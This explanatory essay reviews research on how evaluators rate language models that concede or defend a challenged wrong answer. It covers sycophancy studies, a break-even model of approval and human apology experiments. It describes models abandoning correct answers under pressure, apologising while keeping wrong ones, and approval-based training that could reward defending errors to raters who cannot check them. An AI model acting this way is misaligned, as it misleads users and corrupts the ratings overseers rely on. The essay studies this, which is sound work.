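# How evaluators judge a model that concedes a wrong answer and one that defends it

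## What can a model do when its wrong answer is challenged, and how is its reply judged?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Users notice some of these errors and object, and the model can then admit the error or defend its answer. How much people like the reply matters because developers use human ratings to train models. Psychologists have long studied how people react to admissions and denials from other people, and researchers who work on robots and chatbots have borrowed their methods. Few studies, though, show people both replies to the same wrong answer and ask which they prefer.

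Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model answers "Sydney". The user writes back that this doesn't sound right. The model might reply, "You're right, it isn't Sydney. The capital is Canberra." It might reply, "It is Sydney, the country's largest city and a major financial centre." Or it might reply, "I'm sorry for the confusion. The capital of Australia is Sydney."

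The Canberra reply is a *concession*, meaning that it withdraws the challenged answer or admits that it was wrong. A concession need not include an apology. It may not help the user, since the *replacement answer* may also be wrong (Melbourne, say), or the model may offer none. The reply that argues for Sydney is *persistence*, meaning that it keeps the challenged answer, with or without new arguments. The reply that says sorry and then repeats Sydney is an *apology without concession*. It is a form of persistence, since the user still has the wrong city, but it has its own name because it sounds like a concession.

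Whether a model keeps its answer and whether it apologises are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | With an apology | Without an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the answer | "Sorry, I got that wrong. It's Canberra." | "You're right, it's Canberra." |
| Keeps the answer | "I'm sorry for the confusion. It's Sydney." | "It's Sydney, the country's largest city." |

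Research on human apology helps to explain how a model can apologise and still repeat its wrong answer. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) draws twelve components of an apology from that research. One is the cue, the word "sorry". Others include taking responsibility, showing awareness of the problem and offering a repair. In the paper's example, a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book says sorry, admits that he was careless and offers to replace the book. A chatbot that apologises for the confusion and repeats "Sydney" has supplied only the cue.

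Real conversations contain such half-apologies too. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorted undergraduates' chats into categories, and its apology category includes some replies that gave a corrected answer and one that only explained that ChatGPT could not provide citations. In that data, apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued use. But the category mixes different kinds of reply, and students who chat for longer may run into more errors, so the result does not prove that users reward a model for admitting its mistakes.

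Some replies don't fit the table well. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) uses the label "verbal-only agreement" for a reply that opens by conceding but then keeps a correct answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) separately grades replies that commit to no answer and replies that switch to a wrong one. Both distinctions matter for approval, because a user may feel quite differently about "I was wrong, it's Canberra" and "I was wrong, I don't know".

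### How models reply when a user objects

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, measured the answer and the apology separately, and on a large scale. They prepared 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Fourteen models answered them, and a scripted user then objected to each answer in one of six ways:

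- factual correction ("That's completely false")
- evidence or source ("That's baseless")
- competence ("Your reasoning is flawed")
- established knowledge ("That contradicts standard interpretations")
- role ("You're not qualified to advise on this")
- accountability ("That advice could cause real harm")

Each type of challenge had a mild, a medium and a strong wording, and each question got only the types that suited it. For example, a challenge to the model's right to advise was used only after the model gave advice. This made 2,310 scenarios for each model and 32,340 replies in all.

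Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then labelled every reply on four layers. *Claim outcome* records whether the reply maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim. *Authority positioning* records whether the model kept ownership of the answer, passed the question to an outside expert or source, or yielded to the user. *Social strategy* records whether the reply validated the user, stayed neutral or pushed back. *Evidential support* records whether the reply relied on bare assertion, reasoning, vague appeals to authority or named sources. A separate yes-or-no label records whether the reply explicitly apologised.

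The models kept their claim in 65% of replies and apologised in 33%. They kept the claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of replies without one, so the two behaviours were only weakly related. One model, challenged on its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." Harsher challenges drew more apologies (22.5% of replies to mild wordings, 42.4% to strong ones) without a matching rise in revised claims. Only 2.3% of replies openly pushed back, while 85% validated the user in some way.

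Individual models differed widely from the averages. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller model, in 40%. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B or Grok 4.1 apologised, they kept the claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B more often changed the claim when they apologised. These differences did not follow capability, and Alnasser and colleagues attributed them to choices developers made in training.

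The 65% figure rests on labels with only modest agreement. Two human experts labelled the same 100 replies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 on claim outcome, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The Llama judge reached 0.52 against one of the experts on 320 replies. Much of the disagreement was over when a softened claim stops being the same claim. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67 in both comparisons. With the merged labels, the models kept their claim, whole or softened, in about 83% of replies. The 33% figure is much more reliable than the 65% because the experts agreed almost perfectly on what counts as an apology (0.91).

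A bigger limit is that the scripted user objected to every answer, right or wrong. Two other language models checked the first answers to the fact questions and rated about 96% of them correct. A model that kept a factual claim was therefore usually right to keep it, and the small share of claims replaced (1.5% over all questions) is not alarming. These figures describe behaviour under simulated challenges and don't measure how often a model admits a known error. No rater recorded how much they liked the replies.

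Studies that first sort answers into right and wrong better show how models respond when a wrong answer is challenged. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two very small models on trivia questions. The models corrected wrong answers only about 13% of the time after pushback, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of episodes. The 13% doesn't include every concession, because a model that changes its answer for Australia's capital from Sydney to Melbourne has conceded but is still wrong. *Certainty robustness* (2026) challenged three larger models with "You are wrong!" Each corrected 11 wrong answers, but Gemini 3 Pro also gave up 14 right ones, GPT-5.2 gave up 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93.

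Most of this research is on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user, and it usually measures a "flip rate", the share of answers that change under pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that a flip rate doesn't distinguish correcting an error from giving in to pressure. They also found that newer models still differ widely in how much a user's opinion sways them. On 240 moral vignettes, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts by 25 percentage points more than a control without the opinion, while Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not move. The vignettes have no agreed right answer, so this result measures the models' firmness but not their honesty about errors.

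### What a rating records

"People approve of this reply" can mean several things. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust in automated systems into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Most studies use self-report, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*.

People fill in a trust scale by rating a system on a list of qualities. The scale in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) has a moral half and a performance half. The moral qualities include being truthful, being genuine and having integrity, and the performance qualities are being dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Admitting an error could plausibly raise a model's truthfulness score and lower its capability score, so an average of the two might not change.

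Some studies therefore rate competence separately. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), participants scored a chatbot named Drew from 1 to 7 on the statements "Drew was trustworthy" and "Drew was an expert". Research on *trust repair* (what a person or system says or does to regain trust after a failure) makes a similar distinction. A failure is a *competence violation* if people blame it on a lack of ability or knowledge, and an *integrity violation* if they blame it on dishonesty or broken principle.

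Satisfaction is a vaguer measure, because a high score may reflect the model's answer, its manner or both. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation" on a five-point scale. Separate items asked whether the model had treated their viewpoint respectfully and whether they trusted its information and reasoning. The participants were discussing contested policies, such as a four-day working week, so the model often had no wrong answer to admit.

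In a pairwise preference, a rater sees two replies and picks one. The choice does not record the rater's reason or how strong the preference was, and it applies only to the two replies compared. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied preferences among rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. The results are useful to a designer who has already decided that a chatbot should apologise, but comparing only apologies cannot show whether people would have preferred a firm defence.

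Pairwise preference is also the measure closest to training. In the standard procedure described in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators compare outputs, developers fit a *reward model* to the choices using a formula that turns preferences into scores, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. If evaluators tend to pick persistence over concession, training pushes the model towards persistence, even when its answer was wrong.

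*Reliance* means acting on a system's advice, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They conclude that trust scores don't indicate whether people do this. A person who accepts incorrect advice *over-relies*, whatever level of trust they report. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. The trust they reported differed substantially from the trust their behaviour showed. Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same decision to rely on a system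 when only one of them finds it trustworthy, so a user can accept a chatbot's wrong answer and still resent the chatbot for defending it.

Persuasion is related to approval but easily mistaken for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested language models that argued for assigned positions, some of them false. Among people who disagreed at the start, the models succeeded in 71% of trials in which they never conceded and 8% of those in which they did. A model that concedes stops arguing for its position, so a gap was bound to appear, and it is not evidence that people disliked the models that conceded.

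### What the rater knows

Any of these measures could depend on whether the rater knows that the answer is wrong. "Sydney" is a *visible error* to someone who lives in Canberra, meaning that she knows it is wrong independently of what the model says. She learns nothing new about the first answer if the model concedes, and she would have to reject something she is sure of to believe the model if it persists.

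Someone who has never thought about Australia's capital, by contrast, cannot check either reply and may have objected on a hunch. He has to judge by the reply's tone, the reasons it gives and what he already thinks of chatbots. He is also the person most at risk of over-reliance, and he learns that the model's first answer was wrong only if the model concedes.

A rater may approve of a reply and later learn that it was false. Liang and colleagues studied a similar situation with online participants in a simulated shop. People asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for a chatbot the researchers had trained on immediate ratings, but barely changed (3.69 to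 3.71) for one they had trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

The experiment shows how far approval can fall once people learn the truth, and Liang and colleagues note that training relies mostly on ratings people give before they learn it. Nobody in the shop challenged the chatbot, so the experiment does not compare conceding a wrong answer with defending it.

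## Why might admitting an error cost more approval than defending it?

Admitting an error could lower approval from a rater who can't check the answer, because the rater learns from the admission that the answer was wrong. If the chatbot defends its answer instead, that rater may give it the benefit of the doubt.

Economists have made a similar argument about human experts. *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (Li, 2003) models an adviser who reports twice on whether a project is worth the money, with better information the second time. Only a smart adviser's first report is more accurate than a coin toss. If the second report contradicts the first, the employer has some reason to suspect that the adviser is average, so an average adviser who has begun to doubt his first report may repeat it. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) reaches a related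 result for managers, who want to look like fast learners and eventually become unwilling to change their investments when new information comes in.

Li also shows that changing one's mind can look good, because average advisers repeat themselves so often that, under some conditions, an adviser who reverses an early report is more likely to be a smart one. Everyone in Li's model eventually learns whether the project was good, so sticking to a wrong report is risky. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply and moves on may never learn whether it was right, so defending an error is less risky for the chatbot than for Li's adviser.

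*Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) tested whether people reward consistency. In the study, 64 participants estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, after being told that the number was the same in both. Another 32 participants acted as employers, and each chose one of two estimators for a third task. Employers saw how far apart each estimator's two answers were, but not the answers themselves. Their pay depended on how accurate the chosen estimator was, and 75% chose the more consistent one.

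The employers rewarded consistency, but among the estimators they were choosing between, the more consistent ones were not more accurate. Consistency did go with accuracy in a separate group of 72 people, who made the same estimates with no employer watching. The estimators who knew that an employer would choose between them gave answers much closer together (17 apart on average, against 54 in the separate group). Nobody in this experiment defended or withdrew a challenged answer, so it supports the argument about chatbots only by analogy.

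A concession could also be the more popular reply. Raters may give the chatbot credit for candour. A concession can also include a replacement answer, such as the correct capital of Australia for a user who asked for it. And a rater who knows that the original answer is wrong may be irritated when the chatbot defends it. Which reply gets more approval overall should depend on how many raters know the answer is wrong.

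### A break-even calculation

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations trade off. The rater gives an approval score of 1 to an answer they are sure is right, and 0 to a wrong answer with no other merits or faults.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| k | Share of raters who know the answer is wrong | varies |
| b | The other raters' belief that a defended answer is right | 0.6 |
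| c | Credit for candour when the chatbot concedes | 0.2 |
| v | Credit for a replacement answer | 0 or 0.3 |
| d | Penalty for defending an error the rater knows about | 0.4 |

A concession earns c + v from every rater. A defence earns b from each rater who doesn't know about the error and loses d with each rater who does, so its average score is (1 − k)b − kd. Setting the two scores equal and solving for k gives the break-even share of informed raters:

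k* = (b − c − v) / (b + d)

Persistence scores higher when the share of informed raters is below this value, and concession scores higher when the share is above it.

Suppose first that the chatbot says "I was wrong, I don't know", so v is 0. The break-even share is then (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.4, which means that defending the answer earns more approval on average if fewer than 40% of raters know it is wrong. The concession averages 0.2 regardless of how many raters know, while the defence averages 0.4 if 20% know and 0 if 60% do.

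If the concession includes a replacement answer worth 0.3, the break-even share falls to (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.1, so persistence wins only if fewer than one rater in ten knows about the error. The replacement answer has a large effect because it raises the concession's score with every rater. Irritation lowers the score for persistence only with informed raters, so doubling d to 0.8 in the first example reduces the break-even share only from 0.4 to about 0.29.

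The second example may make conceding look better than it is, because it assumes that raters will value a replacement answer they can't check from a chatbot that has just admitted to being wrong. Chatbots also often drop a claim without replacing it. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested did so in 15.1% of replies, about ten times as often as they offered a replacement. But most of the factual answers in that study were right to begin with, so there was often no better answer to offer. A chatbot that has made a mistake might offer a replacement more often.

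### How much should a defence convince a rater?

The value of b can be worked out from how often a chatbot defends right and wrong answers. Suppose that a rater who has seen the user's objection thinks the answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose also that the chatbot persists in 90% of cases when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

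b = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the chatbot defends 90 right and 60 wrong, so 90 of the 150 defended answers are right. A defence therefore raises the rater's confidence only from 50% to 60%, and most of b comes from the initial 50%. If the chatbot defended right and wrong answers equally often, a defence wouldn't change the rater's confidence. But b would be 0.5 and the break-even share without a replacement answer would be about 0.33, so defending could still earn more approval than admitting the error.

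In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) report real rates to compare with the invented ones. They gave ten language models, several of them now old, 600 four-option multiple-choice questions. A simulated user then proposed a wrong option if the model had answered correctly and the right option if it had not. The table shows their results for five of the models. Its last column applies Bayes' rule to those results, again starting from 50%.

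| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers not corrected | Chance that a kept answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.4% | 0.2% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 20.1% | at least 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 41.0% | at least 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 68.4% | at least 58% |
| Gemma3-4B | 50.1% | 64.2% | at least 44% |

The last column gives minimums because some of the uncorrected answers may be switches from one wrong option to another, which are not persistence. Even so, standing by an answer is much better evidence that the answer is right for some models than for others. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every valid correction, so any answer it kept was almost certainly right. GPT-4o-mini rarely gave up any answer, so its standing by one was little better evidence than in the invented example.

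The rater's starting belief also matters. GPT-4o-mini got 79% of the questions right at the first attempt, and a rater who started from 79% instead of 50% should be at least 84% confident in the answer after a defence. But raters don't know these rates and won't do the calculation. The value b stands for what they actually believe, and they may believe a confident defence more than the chatbot's record justifies.

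Training on approval could also teach a chatbot to defend more of its wrong answers, which would make its defences weaker evidence that it is right. In Falk and Zimmermann's study, employers kept rewarding consistency in the same situation.

### What if chatbots also concede when they are right?

Chatbots also withdraw correct answers, so a concession does not prove an error, though the calculation so far has treated it as proof. In an example from Alnasser and colleagues, a chatbot names London as the capital of the UK, the user objects, and the chatbot apologises and switches to Edinburgh. The more often this happens, the weaker a concession is as evidence that the first answer was wrong.

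At the invented rates, a chatbot concedes 10 of every 100 right answers and 40 of every 100 wrong ones. Ten of those 50 conceded answers were right, so a rater who began at 50% should still think there is a 20% chance that the first answer was correct. SmolLM3-3B, the most compliant model Nee and colleagues tested, accepted every option the user proposed, right or wrong, so its concession should leave the same rater at 50%.

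The wording of the objection also affects how strongly a concession suggests that the original answer was wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned many more right answers than GPT-5.2 did when told "You are wrong!" The milder "Are you sure?" had the opposite result. GPT-5.2 changed 72 right answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to right ones, while Claude abandoned 9 right answers. Raters who could see the chatbot's working might be better at distinguishing a real correction from giving in to pressure. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written work.

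To see how this affects the break-even share, suppose that uninformed raters give the chatbot credit for the chance that its first answer was right, even after it backs down. Call that chance a. The concession now scores c + v + (1 − k)a, and the break-even share becomes:

k* = (b − a − c − v) / (b − a + d)

Conceding loses the chatbot less approval when it reveals less about the error. With a at 0.2 and no replacement answer, the break-even share of informed raters falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If the chatbot concedes right and wrong answers equally often, a and b are both 0.5. The first answer then looks equally good after either reply, so the concession gets more approval for its candour alone, whatever the share of informed raters.

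However, chatbots probably wouldn't become popular by backing down at random. If the first answer was right, any different answer is wrong, so a rater who suspects that the chatbot concedes to everyone should value the replacement less, and may not see the concession as candid. If c and v both fall to zero while a equals b, uninformed raters score the two replies the same.

### Which evidence could supply the numbers?

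Different kinds of research bear on different parts of the calculation:

- Studies of apologies and denials between people can suggest values for c and d, although people may judge a person's honesty and a chatbot's differently.
- Experiments in which everyone sees a machine make a mistake set k at 1. They can compare c + v with −d, but they can't measure b.
- Comparisons between concessions with and without a corrected answer can separate v from c.
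- Research on confident speech can estimate b, provided that the participants can't check the claims.
- User studies of chatbots that give way or stand firm measure the overall difference between the two replies. To interpret that difference, one has to know how many of the users recognised the error.
- Checks of how often annotators catch wrong answers can estimate k for the people whose ratings train models.

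The most direct test would show raters the same wrong answer, with a concession for some and a defence for others, and record which raters knew the answer was wrong.

Even with good values for all five quantities, the calculation would ignore tone, because it gives every concession the same credit and every defence of a known error the same penalty. A polite, reasoned defence might irritate an informed rater much less than a curt one, and a grovelling concession might earn less credit than a plain one.

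Many people use the same chatbot every day, so a single exchange may not show how they react to repeated concessions. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) uses a theoretical model to predict that apologies are more frequent in long relationships, and more frequent early in a relationship than later. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues) reports an experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers who had experienced late rides. In some cases an apology was worse than no message at all, particularly when the company had apologised before. Users might likewise give a chatbot less credit for its fifth concession than for its first, or even penalise it. Uber customers already knew their rides were late, though, so the experiment doesn't show how users react when a chatbot repeatedly admits errors they would otherwise have missed.

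Finally, the calculation leaves out what happens after the rater gives a score, and some raters will later discover that they approved of a false answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an assistant, and some of them saw the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant with a record of arguing for wrong answers persuaded people 48% of the time if they never saw the correct answers, but only 21% if they did. These figures measure persuasion, not approval, but they suggest that b would fall for users who keep finding out that the chatbot was wrong.

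## How do people judge other people who admit an error or refuse to?

Psychology experiments have produced mixed results on whether people judge others more favourably for admitting fault. In a 1988 experiment by Sigal and colleagues, participants watched a mock debate in which one political candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes by denying the charge than by apologising. Other experiments found that people think better of someone who has harmed them if that person apologises. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, argued that both findings could be right because people draw different conclusions from an admission of incompetence than from an admission of dishonesty.

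### Incompetence and dishonesty

Their first experiment asked 200 students to play a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed job interview in which the recruiter tells the candidate that, according to her references, she filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version the references blame her poor knowledge of the tax code (a competence violation). In the other they say she did it on purpose (an integrity violation). The candidate then either admits responsibility, apologises and promises that it won't happen again, or denies responsibility and blames office politics. The recruiter has only hearsay, so the students couldn't know whether the accusation was true.

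After the competence accusation, the students were slightly more willing to hire the candidate if she apologised (4.56 out of 7) than if she denied it (4.22). After the integrity accusation, they were clearly more willing to hire her if she denied it (4.45) than if she apologised (3.57).

Kim and colleagues explain this by what an admission signals. It confirms guilt, which lowers trust, but it also suggests an intention to do better, which raises trust. The balance depends on how much people infer from one failure. They assume that a skilled accountant can have a bad day, so they infer little about her ability from a single mistake and can believe her promise to improve. They infer more from a dishonest act, because they assume that dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them but that honest people never cheat. One admitted fraud therefore seems enough to show that someone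 is dishonest, and later good behaviour does little to change that judgment.

By this reasoning, a chatbot that says Sydney is the capital of Australia should benefit from admitting the error, since it looks like a gap in knowledge. An invented quotation or source might look more like a lie, and admitting to that could hurt the chatbot more.

The scores support only part of the explanation, though. After the competence accusation, the students rated the candidate's competence about the same whether she apologised (4.56) or denied it (4.46), and they would have given her the same amount of responsibility either way. But they rated her integrity higher after the apology (5.32) than after the denial (4.27). The apology seems to have made her look more honest but not more able, which corresponds to the credit for candour in the break-even calculation.

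That calculation also suggested that raters who don't know about an error might prefer a defence, but here they slightly preferred the admission, probably because the students already believed the accusation. In a pilot study with 71 other students, hearing that the candidate didn't know the tax code cut her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68 before she replied. A denial can't help much when people are already so convinced. A chatbot user may initially trust the chatbot's answer much more than a vague objection to it, in which case a defence can help more.

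In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) ran two further experiments, with participants from two countries, on people who neither confirm nor deny an accusation. They found this a poor response to both kinds of violation. Like an apology, it leaves the suspicion of guilt in place, and like a denial, it gives no sign of a wish to improve.

A more recent experiment repeated the competence half of the design with working adults. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland a staged interview with a candidate whose former employer says she emailed sensitive information to her whole department instead of to her supervisor. The candidate either apologises and explains that she didn't know how to set up a distribution list, or denies the accusation and blames her supervisor's unclear instructions.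 Trust in her averaged 5.34 out of 7 after the apology and 4.58 after the denial. Participants' willingness to give her an important task they couldn't monitor differed more, averaging 5.02 after the apology and 3.98 after the denial.

The employees then learned that Anna had helped to keep a local volleyball club going. This raised both groups' opinion of her, and they still judged her more favourably if she had apologised.

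It is hard to say how much of that advantage comes from the admission itself, because the denial also blamed somebody else, which people may dislike for its own sake. The 2004 experiment has the same problem, since the candidate blamed office politics. A chatbot that insists on a wrong answer such as Sydney usually blames nobody.

### What happens when the truth comes out

Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment that is closer to the case of a visible error. They showed 444 students the interviews and then a memo about an investigation by the state accountancy board. Half read that the board had found the candidate guilty, and half that it had cleared her. The table gives the average willingness to hire her, out of 7, in both experiments.

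| What the students knew | Accusation | Apology | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay only | Lack of knowledge | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Hearsay only | Deliberate | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| She was guilty | Lack of knowledge | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| She was guilty | Deliberate | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| She was innocent | Lack of knowledge | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| She was innocent | Deliberate | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When the candidate was accused of a lack of competence, apologising worked slightly better than denial, and much better once the students knew she was guilty. The largest difference was in her perceived integrity, which was 4.60 if she had apologised and 2.62 if she had denied the accusation. Her original mistake was only a gap in her knowledge, but denying it was a lie. A chatbot that defends a wrong answer to someone who knows it is wrong may also risk seeming dishonest.

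These scores roughly indicate how large the combined effect of candour and irritation might be. If we rescale the seven-point ratings to run from 0 to 1, as in the break-even calculation, the gap between apology and denial is about 0.23 for a candidate who was guilty only through ignorance. The invented values for the credit for candour and the penalty for defending a known error added up to 0.6. The conversion is crude, since willingness to hire an accountant isn't the same as approval of a reply, but the invented values may overstate the benefit of conceding.

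The students were less consistent about deliberate wrongdoing. They were much less willing to hire a guilty candidate who had lied about it, but the lie barely lowered their ratings of her on most other measures, including perceived integrity. Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for false denials and suggest that managers may need to create stronger incentives for honesty.

The two rows for an innocent candidate matter because chatbots often withdraw correct answers. When the accusation was about knowledge, apologising for a mistake she hadn't made barely hurt the candidate (5.20 against 5.31). If raters judge chatbots the same way, they may do little to discourage false concessions. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot that drops a right answer may leave the user with a wrong one, whereas the candidate's needless apology left the students no worse off.

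All of these raters were also meeting the candidate for the first time. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on cooperation in which acknowledging an offence worked better than denying it after a short interaction, but denial could work better after a longer one. A regular user of a chatbot might therefore react differently from a first-time user.

### Backing down when the evidence is against you

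*The Self-presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) studies a situation closer to that of a challenged chatbot, which either keeps or withdraws a claim it has just made. In the hiring experiments, a candidate answers for something she did in the past.

Their first study used transcripts from a real competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched their start-ups to investors. After each pitch, the investors asked questions and sometimes presented facts that contradicted the entrepreneur's claims. Only 20 entrepreneurs backed down, but they were more likely to reach the final. John and colleagues describe them as 5.87 times more likely to advance, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference here. With 22 finalists, it implies that about 11 of the 20 who backed down advanced (55%), compared with 11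 of the 64 who did not (17%), which makes those who backed down roughly three times as likely to advance.

The result can't show that backing down helped. Better entrepreneurs may also be better listeners, and some of the 64 may never have faced a fact that gave them reason to back down. Backing down also didn't always mean admitting an error. One entrepreneur had planned to sell insoles. When an investor remarked that the company was really making shoes, the entrepreneur agreed that it could make both. That is closer to being flexible about a business plan than to admitting a factual error.

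The second study tested the idea in an experiment with 311 participants, recruited online, who imagined that they were investors at a similar competition. They read that an experienced moderator had noticed that an entrepreneur's plan left out labour costs, which made his projected profits 5% too high. The entrepreneur then either corrected the figures or insisted that they were right. Participants were much more willing to see him advance if he corrected the figures (4.95 out of 7, against 3.45). They also thought him more intelligent (5.13 against 3.97) but less confident (4.50 against 5.65), and perceived intelligence had the larger influence on their decision.

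Everyone in this experiment knew about the mistake because the instructions identified it. The entrepreneur also gave a corrected projection when he conceded, so his advantage may come from fixing the problem as well as admitting it.

In the third study, 186 people chose between two job candidates who had taken part in a debate. After a moderator presented facts that contradicted both of them, one changed his position and the other kept his. Each participant compared a concession with a refusal, which makes this study the closest in this research to the pairwise preferences that developers collect. When the job was engineer, 72.9% picked the candidate who had backed down. When it was motivational speaker, 48.9% did, so refusing to back down brought no real advantage even there. A separate survey had shown that people value intelligence more in an engineer and confidence more in a motivational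 speaker.

The last two studies examined why so few of the entrepreneurs backed down if doing so makes a good impression. In the fourth, 198 people took a position on why an indigenous community in Chile had refused a power company's offers for its land, and then read an interview that contradicted their position. They correctly predicted that changing their minds would make them look more intelligent and less confident. But they expected a gain in perceived intelligence of only 0.65 points, while observers in a separate pilot study rated the intelligence of people who backed down 1.36 points higher than that of people who did not.

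The fifth study put 816 people in the same situation and paid them according to how others would judge them. It made no difference to how often they backed down whether they were paid for looking confident or for showing good judgement. They backed down somewhat more often when one person would see their decision (56.3%) than when 20 people would (50.6%). John and colleagues take this as evidence that people refuse to back down because they want to save face, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even if embarrassment explains why people persist, a chatbot may persist for different reasons, such as what its training rewarded.

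### How far can the 2019 paper be trusted?

Journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, over concerns about their data. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published what it called evidence of fraud in four papers she co-authored. It said that, to the best of its knowledge, none of her co-authors had collected data for the studies concerned or helped collect it. Gino denies wrongdoing.

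Six of Gino's co-authors then set up a project called Many Co-Authors to establish where the data in her other papers came from. They contacted 143 co-authors about 138 papers (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). For each study, the organizers ask whether Gino was involved in collecting the data, whether the co-authors have or had the raw data, and whether the data needed to reproduce the results are available.

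The 2019 paper's entry in the Many Co-Authors list has the figures 3, 0, 3 and 3. Given the questions, these most likely mean that the entry covers three studies, that Gino collected data for none of them, and that both kinds of data exist for all three. The paper has five main studies, so the entry may not cover them all.

That is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check. Many Co-Authors publishes the answers as it receives them and doesn't vouch for their accuracy. In *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project*, Gino cites this lack of validation as a reason for not taking part and says it lets co-authors blame her for their own flawed studies. The finding that people prefer someone who backs down therefore deserves somewhat less weight than the advantage of apologizing after a competence violation, which a separate team reproduced in Switzerland.

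### When persistence or silence wins more trust

*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2022) found that people place more trust in decision makers who keep investing in a course of action that is going badly. These decision makers also turned out to be more trustworthy.

This is consistent with the preference for entrepreneurs who back down, because the two kinds of persistence are different. Someone who keeps funding a failing project may be honouring a promise, which is a good reason to trust them, and they can do so while admitting that the project is failing. An entrepreneur who insists that a wrong profit figure is right is only defending a false claim, as is a chatbot that repeats the wrong answer "Sydney".

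Research on professions that publish their own mistakes is also divided. *No Harm in Being Self-Corrective* (Altenmüller et al., 2021) found that the public saw researchers as more trustworthy and credible when they criticised their own work and said they intended to reform. *The Corrections Dilemma*, a study of news outlets, found that corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet.

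The news result is the clearest sign among these studies that admitting an error can reduce trust, perhaps because many readers learn of the mistake only from the correction. But an outlet that doesn't correct a story usually says nothing about it, while a chatbot normally has to reply when someone challenges its answer. An outlet that publicly defended a false story might lose more trust than one that corrected it.

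### Why the results differ

The findings differ largely because the observers knew different things. Observers who knew that the person was wrong preferred an admission, whether they were judging an accountant the board had found guilty or an entrepreneur who had left out his labour costs. The results are more mixed where the truth was uncertain or where the admission itself revealed the mistake. Users who object to a chatbot's answer because they know it is wrong resemble the observers who knew of the error, unlike an annotator who doesn't know the capital of Australia.

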